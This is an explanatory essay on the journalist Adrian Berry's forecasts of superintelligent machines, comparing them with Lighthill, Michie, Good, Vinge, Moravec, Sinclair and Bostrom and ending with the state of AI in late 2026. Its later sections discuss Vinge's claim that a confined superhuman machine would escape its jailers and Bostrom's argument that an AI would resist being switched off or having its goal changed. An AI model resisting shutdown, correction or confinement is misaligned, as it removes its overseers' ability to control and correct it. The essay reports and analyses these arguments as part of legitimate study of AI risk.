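# Adrian Berry's predictions of machines more intelligent than people

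## Who Adrian Berry was and what was believed about AI when he wrote

Adrian Berry (1937–2016) was a British science journalist who wrote popular books about the far future and forecast, among other things, machines more intelligent than people. His family owned the *Daily Telegraph* for sixty years, as a fellow science writer recalls in Sciencebase's *Hand it to Adrian Berry RIP*. He was the paper's science correspondent from 1977 to 1996 and then its consulting editor for science. He was already known as a futurist when he became correspondent, because his book *The Next Ten Thousand Years* (1974) had been a bestseller, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Berry, Adrian*. He went on to publish *The Super-Intelligent Machine* in 1983 and *The Next 500 Years* in 1995. He became Viscount Camrose in 2001. His son Jonathan, the next viscount, was Britain's first minister for AI, from March 2023 to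 July 2024.

Berry's strength was plain explanation. The Sciencebase memoir describes a dinner at which its author, then a young prize-winner, talked about "chirality". Berry asked what the word meant and, when told it meant "handedness", suggested saying that instead. SF Encyclopedia describes one of his physics books, *The Iron Sun* (1977), as lively "if not altogether rigorous".

Berry's forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence (a machine that outdoes the ablest people at most or all intellectual work) are of interest because they were early and written for the general public. *The Super-Intelligent Machine* appeared ten years before the essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that popularized the phrase "technological singularity", and three decades before the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The British public had recently had good reason to think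 that artificial intelligence was a failure.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, was receiving more and more requests to fund AI. Edinburgh and Sussex were the two chief centres. Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, the DEC PDP-10, because most researchers in the United States used one. The Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair at Cambridge and was an authority on fluid flow. He had never worked on AI, and the Council presented this as a guarantee of impartiality. But it also gave him a preliminary steer, as Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?*, a study that draws on Lighthill's papers. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, an archivist's account for the Royal Society, adds that the Council already suspected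 British AI of failing to deliver what it had promised.

Lighthill spent two months on reading, letters and conversation, and called the resulting report a "highly personal view". He finished it in July 1972. The Council published it early in 1973 with four replies. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online archive, reproduces the whole volume.

Lighthill sorted research by its long-term purpose. Category A, "Advanced Automation", covered machines meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, built to test theories in biology and psychology. Category B lay between them, and he called it both a "Bridge" and "Building Robots". By a robot he meant any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, including a chess program.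 He argued that A belonged to engineering and C to the life sciences, so AI was a single field only if B was worth doing. Researchers looking for general intelligence were working in B.

Lighthill thought A and C respectable, though well short of what their practitioners had hoped. He thought B a failure, bad enough to raise doubts about whether AI was a valid field. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by search must choose among several options at each step, and with n options and r steps there are n^r paths to examine. Ten options give a million paths after six steps and a million million after twelve. Faster hardware helps very little, since with ten options a step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Programs avoided the explosion only where their programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge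 about one narrow subject, and Lighthill concluded that in those cases the intelligence was the programmers' own. The best chess programs of 1972 played like English county club players, and masters beat them easily. He admired Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could converse in English about coloured blocks on a table, but he noted that a large computer could only just keep up a slow conversation about them.

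Several "able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill with much larger expectations. They raised the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale in the 1980s, and of machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by the year 2000. Lighthill answered by comparing the field's earlier predictions with its performance, and wrote that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". His list of some fifty people whose writings or advice he had used includes I. J. Good, the statistician who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but Lighthill did not take up that argument. He also declined to look past the end of the century, because he thought speculation about anything later was too uncertain to guide research. He held that superhuman machine intelligence was not in sight before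 2000 and that a funding council should not spend money as if it were, but he never tried to show that it was impossible.

Bushell relates that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" in the academic establishment that lasted almost a decade, and by 1979 Edinburgh's AI department was down to four academic staff. Lighthill had made no costed recommendations, but he had told the people who controlled the funding that category B would lose prestige and then funding. Bundy, who had joined Edinburgh in 1971, claims in the abstract of a talk, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that the damage was worldwide. That is harder to attribute to one British document, since the American effort was at least twenty times larger and had its own military backers.

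### The replies

Two of the four scientists whose comments the Council printed largely agreed with Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh itself, argued that the main justification for AI was what it could show about human thought, and proposed calling such work "cognitive science".

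Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wanted the B in category B to stand for "basic". He thought its aim was to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and that ideas had mostly passed from B to the other two categories. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and spent much of their time looking for ways round it. He argued that the failed forecasts were no surprise, since it would have been remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in twenty-five years what evolution took a million to produce. But he conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program devise its own rules of thumb, and that much British work was about seven years behind the American.

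Donald Michie, the founder of the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which are laboratory equipment for the science of aerodynamics. One of those Americans, John McCarthy of Stanford, made a similar point in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. He argued that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main business, the study of problem solving independently of both applications and brains. McCarthy also acknowledged that inventors of general-purpose schemes had published predictions with specific dates and had been wrong, and that he himself stood to lose £250 if chess programs did not get past the level of a good amateur by 1978.

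The quarrel spread beyond specialists. In June 1973, at the Royal Institution, Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory in a debate for BBC television.

### Michie's article and the poll of computer scientists

Michie made his fullest public case for the field in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature* on 23 February 1973 (Michie, 1973). The article cites Lighthill only once, for the date the field began, but much of it bears on the combinatorial explosion. Michie's best example is DENDRAL, a Stanford program that works out the structure of a chemical compound from laboratory measurements. The atoms of one ether have 11,428,365 possible arrangements. DENDRAL cut these to 22,366 by applying its stored chemical theory to the compound's mass spectrum, and a further measurement, by nuclear magnetic resonance, left one. Lighthill praised the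 program but classed it as automation. He took it as proof that success requires detailed knowledge of a single subject, whereas Michie took it as a source of general mechanisms.

Michie also proposed testing progress against seven abilities that a primitive but complete intelligent system would need, including forming a picture of its surroundings, making plans, recovering when a plan fails, and learning from its record. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon and back scored on only one of the seven, because its world was simple and its programmers had provided for every probable event. A trip to the tobacconist would be much harder for a machine, since the stairs may be blocked or the front door locked. Michie reported that each of the seven abilities already existed in some laboratory system, and that complete working models "at the most primitive level" seemed not far off. He admitted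 that the most important ability, drawing general rules from particular cases, was the one researchers understood least.

Michie said there was no objective basis for predicting when machines would reach the human level. Instead, he offered a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, and printed their estimates as a graph. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, part of a later project that collects forecasts about AI, the graph shows that fewer than a third expected human-level machines by 1992, almost another third by 2022, and the rest later still, with a median of fifty years. So the correspondents who promised Lighthill superhuman machines by 2000 were much more optimistic than most of their colleagues. Lighthill himself wrote that the publicised claims went further than most workers expected.

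Most of Michie's respondents thought that success in building such machines would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half rated it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. These answers are striking for 1972, but they are weak evidence because Michie did not say how many people answered the takeover question or how the pollsters chose the sixty-seven respondents. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

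He also had a more concrete worry, which came from a working party that met at Lake Como in June 1972 under the Rockefeller Foundation. It was that computer networks would come to run a city's electricity, traffic, police and banking, and would eventually gain the power to plan and decide. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. The remedies he listed included auditing the programs and writing other programs to explain them.

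### Japan's Fifth Generation and Britain's Alvey programme

By 1983 industrial competition had changed the mood again. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and big electronics firms had joined in a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The plan combined hardware that carries out many steps at once with a programming language suited to logical inference, so that a machine could quickly draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that they must match the effort or lose their technical lead. *Newsweek* put the project on its cover that July.

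Britain responded with the Alvey programme, a national research effort in advanced computing that began in 1983. Its AI component grew out of the research council's September 1982 meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" and paid for a rapid expansion at Edinburgh. A month after that meeting, Needham, who had sided with Lighthill ten years before, co-wrote a review that, as Agar records, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

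None of this refuted Lighthill. The systems popular in 1983 relied on large amounts of expert knowledge about a narrow subject, as he had said successful programs would. In a 1986 interview he maintained that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". But money and public excitement had returned. Berry's *The Super-Intelligent Machine* came out in London in the same year as Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book and the start of Alvey.

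### Whether it would work and whether it would turn out well

Feasibility optimism is the belief that people can and will build superhuman machine intelligence, and outcome optimism is the belief that building it will turn out well for them. A person can hold either belief without the other. Lighthill rejected the first, at least for the twentieth century. He expressed no view on the second in his report, because he didn't expect machines to become powerful enough to raise the question. Michie was confident that the research would succeed and hopeful about most of its effects, but he took the loss of control seriously enough to propose remedies.

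A person could also doubt that machines would rival people and still fear their effects. An MIT academic who reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books in 1983 thought the ambition to match the whole range of the human mind was as absurd as it had been in 1958, when two pioneers of the field announced it for the "visible future". The reviewer also dreaded the effects of much less capable machines, from better weapons to robot companions programmed to feign interest in old people's stories. Longuet-Higgins had ended his reply to Lighthill with a similar fear, that automation pursued without regard to the study of the mind would "inflict multiple injuries on human society".

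The two beliefs need different evidence. Better programs and faster computers support the first, but they cannot settle the disagreement among Michie's respondents about a takeover, and may make it more pressing. A forecaster such as Berry could therefore be right that the machines were coming and wrong about what they would do. Neither SF Encyclopedia nor the Sciencebase memoir connects Berry with the Lighthill report, so the report is part of the background to his books, but there is no ground for treating them as a reply to it.

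## What his books said about machines more intelligent than people

Little of Berry's writing about the future is easy to consult, and the part that is hardly touches on machines. The best evidence is one paragraph by Berry from *The Next Ten Thousand Years*, which a reader copied out. The next best is SF Encyclopedia's signed entry, followed by readers' comments, a summary of one book and a recollection by his son. None of these sources covers when Berry expected superhuman machine intelligence, how he thought people would build it, how it would affect employment or what safeguards he wanted. They do show what he thought about attempts to stop technical progress, which bears on what anyone could do about a dangerous machine.

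### *The Next Ten Thousand Years* (1974)

In *The next ten thousand years*, Berry (1974) argued that growth need have no end. Alex, one of six readers who commented on Goodreads, says the opening chapter tries to refute warnings about shortages of energy and raw materials. People would then expand into space. The readers recall schemes to colonise the Moon and to terraform Venus and Mars, which means altering the planets until people can live on them. Engineers would also take Jupiter apart and use the material for a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures round the Sun that captures its energy. To overcome the distances between stars, Berry proposed wormholes, hypothetical short cuts through space.

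SF Encyclopedia describes the topics of this book and two others as mostly physics and speculative technology. None of the six Goodreads readers mentions thinking machines. The book may still discuss them, since people who write a few lines about a book decades after it came out tend to pick the most spectacular parts, such as the one about Jupiter.

Two of the readers loved the book's ambition, and two others attacked its reasoning. Berry proposed to make Venus habitable by scattering algae in its atmosphere to absorb the carbon dioxide. One reader objects that photosynthesis needs water, which Venus almost entirely lacks. Alex mocks a paragraph in which fusion power and plastics replace oil and metal when they run out, because plastics were themselves made from oil. Alex also notes that Berry dismissed scarcity in his first chapter, then brought it back whenever he needed a motive for a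 huge project such as settling the Moon. People might still reach the same goals some other way, but these faults in Berry's reasoning are a reason not to rely on his claims about how or when anything would happen.

### The argument from Francis Bacon

The paragraph of Berry's own prose comes from the last chapter, whose hero is Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher (died 1626) who urged scholars to study nature by experiment and use the results. Another Goodreads reader, who admired the book and copied out the passage, calls the whole of it a love letter to Bacon.

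Berry wrote that mechanisation was already a long-term trend when Bacon gave it a powerful new push. He said that two twentieth-century rulers, Hitler and Mao, had rebelled against Bacon's philosophy. In his account, Hitler drove scientists out of Germany and failed, while Mao, who had a more flexible mind, changed his policy when he saw that it was ruining China. Berry concluded that every future rebellion would also fail, even if it seemed at first to succeed, and whether it was fought by propaganda, terrorism or all-out war. The Baconian scheme "can be delayed, but it cannot be stopped". He warned that people who challenged it risked the kind of response that Japan's warlords received at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

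According to Alex, Berry also argued in the same chapter that only one course of technical progress was possible, and that this might be evidence that the universe was optimised for it. That argument depends on ruling out every other course, but Alex complains that Berry gave no serious attention to alternatives such as renewable energy.

The historical argument is the stronger of the two because its examples imply a mechanism. A country that turns against science grows weaker, and then either its rivals defeat it or its rulers change their minds. Vinge later stated the mechanism explicitly in a passage quoted on a Roanoke College web page. He argued that automation brings such an advantage that anyone who forbids an advance only ensures that someone else makes it.

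Berry's paragraph is about mechanisation in general, so applying it to superhuman machines extends what he wrote. Anyone who accepted his argument would have to give up hope of a permanent ban. A country that renounced the machine alone would be in the worst position, because it would face rivals who had built one. Delay would still be possible, and it could be valuable if people spent the time learning how to make the machine safe, though Berry did not say so in the paragraph. He called opponents of the Baconian scheme "enemies of human progress", which hardly describes a scientist who welcomes nearly all research and objects to one invention.

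Berry inferred from two failed rebellions that all future ones would fail, but two cases are little evidence for a law of history. The Spectator (1975) complained that the optimists of the day often relied on little more than the fact that society had always survived so far, and Berry's argument has a similar weakness. His cases are also the wrong kind. Berry described Hitler and Mao as rejecting a whole way of thinking, and neither tried to forbid a single dangerous technology while keeping the rest of science.

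The mechanism also depends on a rival country, since Germany and Japan lost to countries whose laboratories and factories were still working. No such rival would exist if every country able to build a dangerous machine kept to a ban, or if a war wrecked them all. Berry insisted that even a "holocaust" could not stop the scheme, but neither of his examples comes close to showing that. A universal ban might be very hard to negotiate and enforce, but that does not make it historically impossible.

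The claim is also hard to test because Berry set no limit on how long a delay could last, so even a ban that held for three centuries would not count against him. Alex points out that some of the book's projects have stalled for ordinary social and political reasons, and that Berry expected the cuts in space funding after the Apollo Moon landings to be temporary. Cuts in government funding were enough to prevent a lunar colony, and the British research council had likewise largely stopped funding AI after the Lighthill report. AI funding returned within ten years, which fits Berry's formula well enough, but the episode also shows that a budget decision can slow a technology more effectively than the rebellions he had in mind.

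Berry's argument supports optimism that machines more intelligent than people can be built, but has no bearing on whether the outcome would be good. The atomic bomb, which he used to show that progress always wins, is also the clearest example of an invention that people had reason to fear. One Goodreads reader writes that Berry "has no problem contemplating the end of human life", but does not explain what Berry thought might cause it or whether he expected anything to take people's place.

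### *The Super-Intelligent Machine* (1983)

Berry's *The Super-Intelligent Machine*, which Jonathan Cape published on 10 March 1983, is the book that matters most to this subject and the hardest to find out about. General web searches turn up neither its text nor a review, though the archives of *New Scientist*, *Nature* and the newspapers may hold one. Setting out its argument premise by premise would require a copy. The argument can't be inferred from the title, which would suit a prediction, a warning or a popular survey of computing equally well.

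*Why Britain's AI minister isn't a tech bro* (Fraser, 2023) quotes Berry's son Jonathan, then AI minister, as saying that the book was about AI and that he must have read it when he was about eleven. He was 53 at the time of the interview, so he was actually twelve or thirteen when the book came out. This childhood memory, some forty years old, is good evidence of the book's subject but no evidence of its conclusions.

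He also recalled that his father was very keen on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film in which a computer called HAL 9000 tries to kill the crew of a spaceship. He described his own boyhood fascination with HAL, and said he loved the way it could do things that none of the humans expected, such as lip-reading. He did not tell Fraser what his father thought of HAL, and his father could have liked the film without believing that real computers would behave like that.

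The son's opinions about AI are much better documented than the father's. The son described himself as deeply optimistic, called the risks "very, very substantial", and said the trick was to find ways for AI systems to align their goals with human needs. In effect, he hoped people would solve the control problem, which is how to make a machine act as its makers intend when it is more capable than they are. He did not attribute any of these views to his father's book.

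### *The Next 500 Years* (1995) and the decline of the state

Berry made long-range predictions again twelve years later. A summary of the American edition, Berry (1996), *The next 500 years*, compares his task to asking Galileo, Columbus or Jules Verne to imagine the late twentieth century. In Doug's Library's *The Next 500 Years*, a university teacher looking for books for a 1996 freshman seminar found some of the predictions interesting and noted that Berry tried to justify them from recent history. He was therefore still arguing from the past to the future. The teacher thought the book solid but somewhat boring, and spoiled by "a big, sour dose of politics".

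Neither account mentions machines, so it is unknown whether Berry kept, dropped or redated anything he had written about them in 1983. *The Next 500 Years* (1995) should be the easiest of the three books to check, because Book Guild reissued it as an e-book in 2015.

The politics that annoyed the teacher are clearer in a later book, *The Giant Leap* (1999), which is mainly about travel to the stars. SF Encyclopedia says it argues for the "inevitable primacy of corporate enterprise" and reads like a libertarian tract. An online review, *Adrian Berry*, describes a chapter called "The Twilight of the State", in which Berry predicted that the internet and encryption would bring down government and taxation. He believed these were holding private enterprise back from a profitable future in space. The reviewer had hoped to learn why any of this would happen, and thought Berry's political faith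 had kept him from seeing alternatives.

This is the closest Berry came to a forecast about computers and government, and it concerns networks and secret codes, not intelligent machines. It would still matter to anyone worried about such machines, because laws, inspections and licences all need a government strong enough to enforce them, and Berry expected and looked forward to governments losing that strength. His view of the state had also changed in an important way since 1974. In the Bacon passage, a state used a taxpayer-funded weapon to crush the enemies of progress at Hiroshima, but by 1999 he saw the state as one of the obstacles to progress.

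## How his forecasts compare with other arguments and with later events

Berry argued in 1974 that a country that gives up technical progress loses to one that does not. This argument is about societies, and it applies to steam engines as much as to computers. The better-known arguments about superhuman machine intelligence concern how quickly the machines would improve, what they would aim at, and whether people could control them.

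### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the central passage of I. J. Good's 1965 paper. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good called this an intelligence explosion and said human intelligence would be "left far behind". He thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

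He concluded that this would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote Good often leave out this proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. So he considered the machine necessary as well as risky. The proviso is also circular, because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it were already docile, and to make it docile they would first need to solve at least part of the control problem.

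Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces these ideas further back. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Good described the intelligence explosion in a 1959 lecture. He said it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

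The weak point is the claim that improvement would run away. A machine that can design a better machine might still find each improvement harder than the last. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the formula that Bostrom used for this:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Suppose machines do all the research, so effort grows in proportion to their intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even as the machines become more intelligent.

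Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Brundage quotes, thought that AI research might hit "a kind of wall" of growing complexity. He suggested that the same wall might explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not super-intelligent. The researcher Katja Grace questioned the other half of the ratio because she found little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster. Neither objection rules out an intelligence explosion, but they show that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

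### Vinge's four routes

Vinge accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady progress of hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed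 out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

He also described what people would see if he was wrong. If single neurons were much more powerful than most researchers believed, the brain could be ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992. People would then be unable to automate hardware design, so hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s and no runaway would follow.

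Vinge was pessimistic about controlling such machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could use their results safely. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year of thinking time for every half-minute of the jailers' time and, Vinge argued, would surely find a way out. He also did not think that built-in rules would work, because any rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous version.

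Berry listed human extinction as one possible result. For a while he hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building machines, but he ended up unsure. He thought enhanced people would form a "rather sinister elite" with the aggressive instincts of an evolved animal, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

### Bostrom's case for solving control first

Vinge argued mainly by analogy. Bostrom tried to show why a machine with no ill will could still be dangerous, and Brundage sets out the two claims that argument rests on.

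Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because intelligence measures only how well an agent achieves its goals. A mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, have the sole aim of counting blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Even the grass-counter would have reasons to gain resources, so that it could count more, and to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would stop the counting.

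Together these claims explain why Bostrom wanted people to solve the control problem before they built the machine. People often fix a faulty device after it goes wrong, but a machine with the wrong goal and more ability than its makers would have both a reason to stop them from fixing it and the means to do so. Choosing the right goal is hard because the machine would do what people asked for, which may not be what they meant. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a machine told to keep people safe and happy, which might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

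Orthogonality establishes only that a very intelligent machine could have a harmful goal, not how likely that is. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged a forerunner of the convergence argument, by the researcher Steve Omohundro, to be much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Bostrom's fear of a sudden takeover also assumes that one project could get far ahead of all the others. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this, arguing that intelligence consists of many separate skills and there is "no one place to improve it".

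### Moravec, Sinclair and the optimists of Berry's day

Two technologists made optimistic forecasts within a few years of *The Super-Intelligent Machine*. One was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford's AI laboratory. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he calculated that a brain with 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, had roughly a million times the power of a PDP-10, the computer that Edinburgh had wanted. Because the cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years, he expected a ten-million-dollar machine with enough power for human-level thought by the start of the twenty-first century.

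Moravec used evolution to estimate when the intelligence itself would arrive. He reasoned that evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, and about as long for each of the next two steps, to simple vertebrates and then to people. Technology had gone from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so he expected "truly smart machines by 2010".

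Berry thought these machines would make themselves smarter still, spread into space and leave people behind. He thought even benevolent machines would threaten human existence, since they would compete with people for the same place in the world and cost less to keep. He was still cheerful about this, because the machines would take human culture with them, and people who objected to being left behind might transfer their minds into computers.

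Clive Sinclair, the British maker of home computers, was just as confident. In *Predictions on our computerized future*, Sinclair (1984) thought that engineers might match the complexity of the brain in ten or twenty years. He predicted that machines would surpass people in "decades, not centuries" and then design their own successors. He expected this to bring a golden age like that of ancient Athens, with machines in place of the slaves, but he did not explain why machines cleverer than their owners would keep serving them.

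Sinclair and Moravec both thought nobody would stop the process. Sinclair said some people would try and fail. Moravec's reason was close to Berry's. He argued that if the United States gave up technical development, either its trading partners or the Soviet army would overwhelm it.

### Where Berry fits

The table sets these positions beside what is known of Berry's.

| Writer | Why machines would overtake people | Date | Outcome | Control |
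|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Machines design better machines | Probably before 2001 | The last invention people need make | Depends on a docile machine |
| Moravec, 1978 | Cheaper computing, self-improvement and competition | 2010 | Machines replace people but keep their culture | No plan, though people could become machines |
| Sinclair, 1984 | Electronics as complex as the brain | "Decades, not centuries" | A golden age | No plan |
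| Vinge, 1993 | Any of four routes, driven by competition | 2005–2030 | Possibly extinction | Confinement and built-in rules both fail |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Advantages of digital minds, including self-improvement | Sizeable chance by mid-century | Catastrophe by default, great benefits if managed well | People must solve it first |
| Berry, 1974 | Rivalry keeps mechanisation going | None known | None known | None known |

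Good explained why machine intelligence might grow very quickly once it reached a certain level, while Berry explained why nobody would halt the work that leads to that level. Moravec and Vinge, who later discussed machine intelligence in detail, used both arguments. Berry was close to them on the one point that nobody would halt the work, and he published his version four years before Moravec and nineteen years before Vinge.

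That does not make Berry a source for either of them. Vinge quotes Good and cites Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, so he clearly drew on both. No comparable evidence connects any of these writers with Berry, or shows that Berry had read Good.

Bostrom proposed that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Brundage found this sensible but short of detail. The policy is compatible with Berry's view that progress can be delayed but "cannot be stopped", because it only requires inventions to arrive in a safer order.

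Moravec's article also raises a problem for Berry's forecast that people would settle the Moon, Venus and Mars. Moravec noted that Apollo had put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, while the Viking project had landed machines on Mars for one billion. Machines need no air and tolerate extreme temperatures, so if they became as intelligent as people, there would be little economic reason to send people.

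### Scoring the forecasts

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a claim that events could prove false, and a baseline, which is how well a simple rule would have done without special insight. Sinclair made one such forecast when he wrote that manufacturing would provide less than a tenth of British employment by the end of the 1980s. He was wrong, as it still provided well over a tenth in 1990. He correctly predicted personal telephones that would reach their owners anywhere, but he gave no date, so that prediction earns less credit.

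No dated claim by Berry about computers has been found, so his forecasts on the subject of his 1983 book cannot be scored. This should not count against him, because the book may contain a dozen dated forecasts. Three of his other predictions involve electronics or space, and all three are known only from readers' accounts.

Berry's forecast closest to computing hardware is his case for a healthy space industry making vacuum tubes and cathode-ray monitors. A reader of his 1974 book describes this as having aged badly. Space does offer a free vacuum, but chips had already replaced tubes in computers by 1974, and flat screens later replaced the monitors. Assuming that the move to solid-state electronics would continue would have produced a better forecast.

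In *The Giant Leap* (1999), Berry predicted that the internet and encryption would bring down government and taxation. This has not happened after twenty-seven years, although the prediction cannot strictly fail because he set no deadline. He also assumed, again without a deadline, that the cuts to space exploration after Apollo would be temporary. More than fifty years later nobody lives on the Moon, and a forecaster who assumed that spending would stay well below its Apollo peak would have done well.

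The other writers did give dates. Good's passed at the end of 2000 and Moravec's in 2010. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet accomplished the tasks that the field's founders set out in 1955, such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. They also suggest testing a forecast that extends a historical pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. Moravec's comparison with evolution does badly on this test. If worms had taken another 200 million years to evolve into vertebrates, engineers would not have taken any longer to invent the transistor, so the match between the timetables of evolution and computing looks like a coincidence. The falling cost of computing was a much better guide, since it is hard to think of a small change in history that would have stopped it.

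Vinge's window is still open. Hardware did not stop improving in the early 2000s, so the warning sign that he described did not appear.

### Experts and non-experts

Berry was a journalist, but Armstrong and colleagues found little difference between the dates predicted by AI experts and non-experts. Their database held 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The same pattern appeared among experts, non-experts and forecasters whose dates had already passed.

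This shows that experts disagreed with one another as widely as everyone else did, and that they made the same kind of guess as people whose guesses had failed. The authors had expected this, because experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody gets repeated feedback on when human-level AI will arrive. The findings do not measure accuracy directly, since many of the predicted dates still lay in the future.

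Berry's profession should count neither for nor against his forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a non-expert's forecast entirely on its stated reasoning, whoever made it. Berry gives no such reasoning for his forecasts about machines.

The authors also distinguished between grind, progress that comes reliably from effort and money, and insight, which needs unexpected ideas and whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A proof found with the help of AI settled it in November 2026. Machines can evidently now contribute to insight as well as grind, but that doesn't make it easier to predict when the next insight will come.

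### The position in late 2026

Good's argument depends on machines designing machines, and they now do part of that work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported on the research tasks that its staff give to AI agents. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In Bostrom's formula, machines are supplying a growing share of the optimization power, but it is still unclear how fast recalcitrance is rising.

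People who follow the field still disagree about the date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Patel's forecast falls within Vinge's window, while Erdil's median would make Vinge about ten years too early. Under either forecast, the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll, whose median estimate was fifty years, were closer than Good or Moravec.

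All of this supports feasibility optimism much more than outcome optimism. Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Sinclair expected rapid progress to end in a golden age, while Bostrom considered rapid progress a serious possibility and thought it would end in catastrophe unless people prepared for it. Either of them would have expected roughly the progress that occurred, so it barely changes the odds between their views.

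The situation that would test outcome optimism has not yet arisen. Good's proviso concerns a machine that surpasses people at everything, and Vinge's prisoner can outthink its jailers. Present systems have helped to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century, but OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Good behaviour from such systems is encouraging, but a machine may accept being switched off only because it cannot prevent it. Researchers can still correct systems that behave badly. Bostrom's argument is about the point at which correction stops working, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare for that point.
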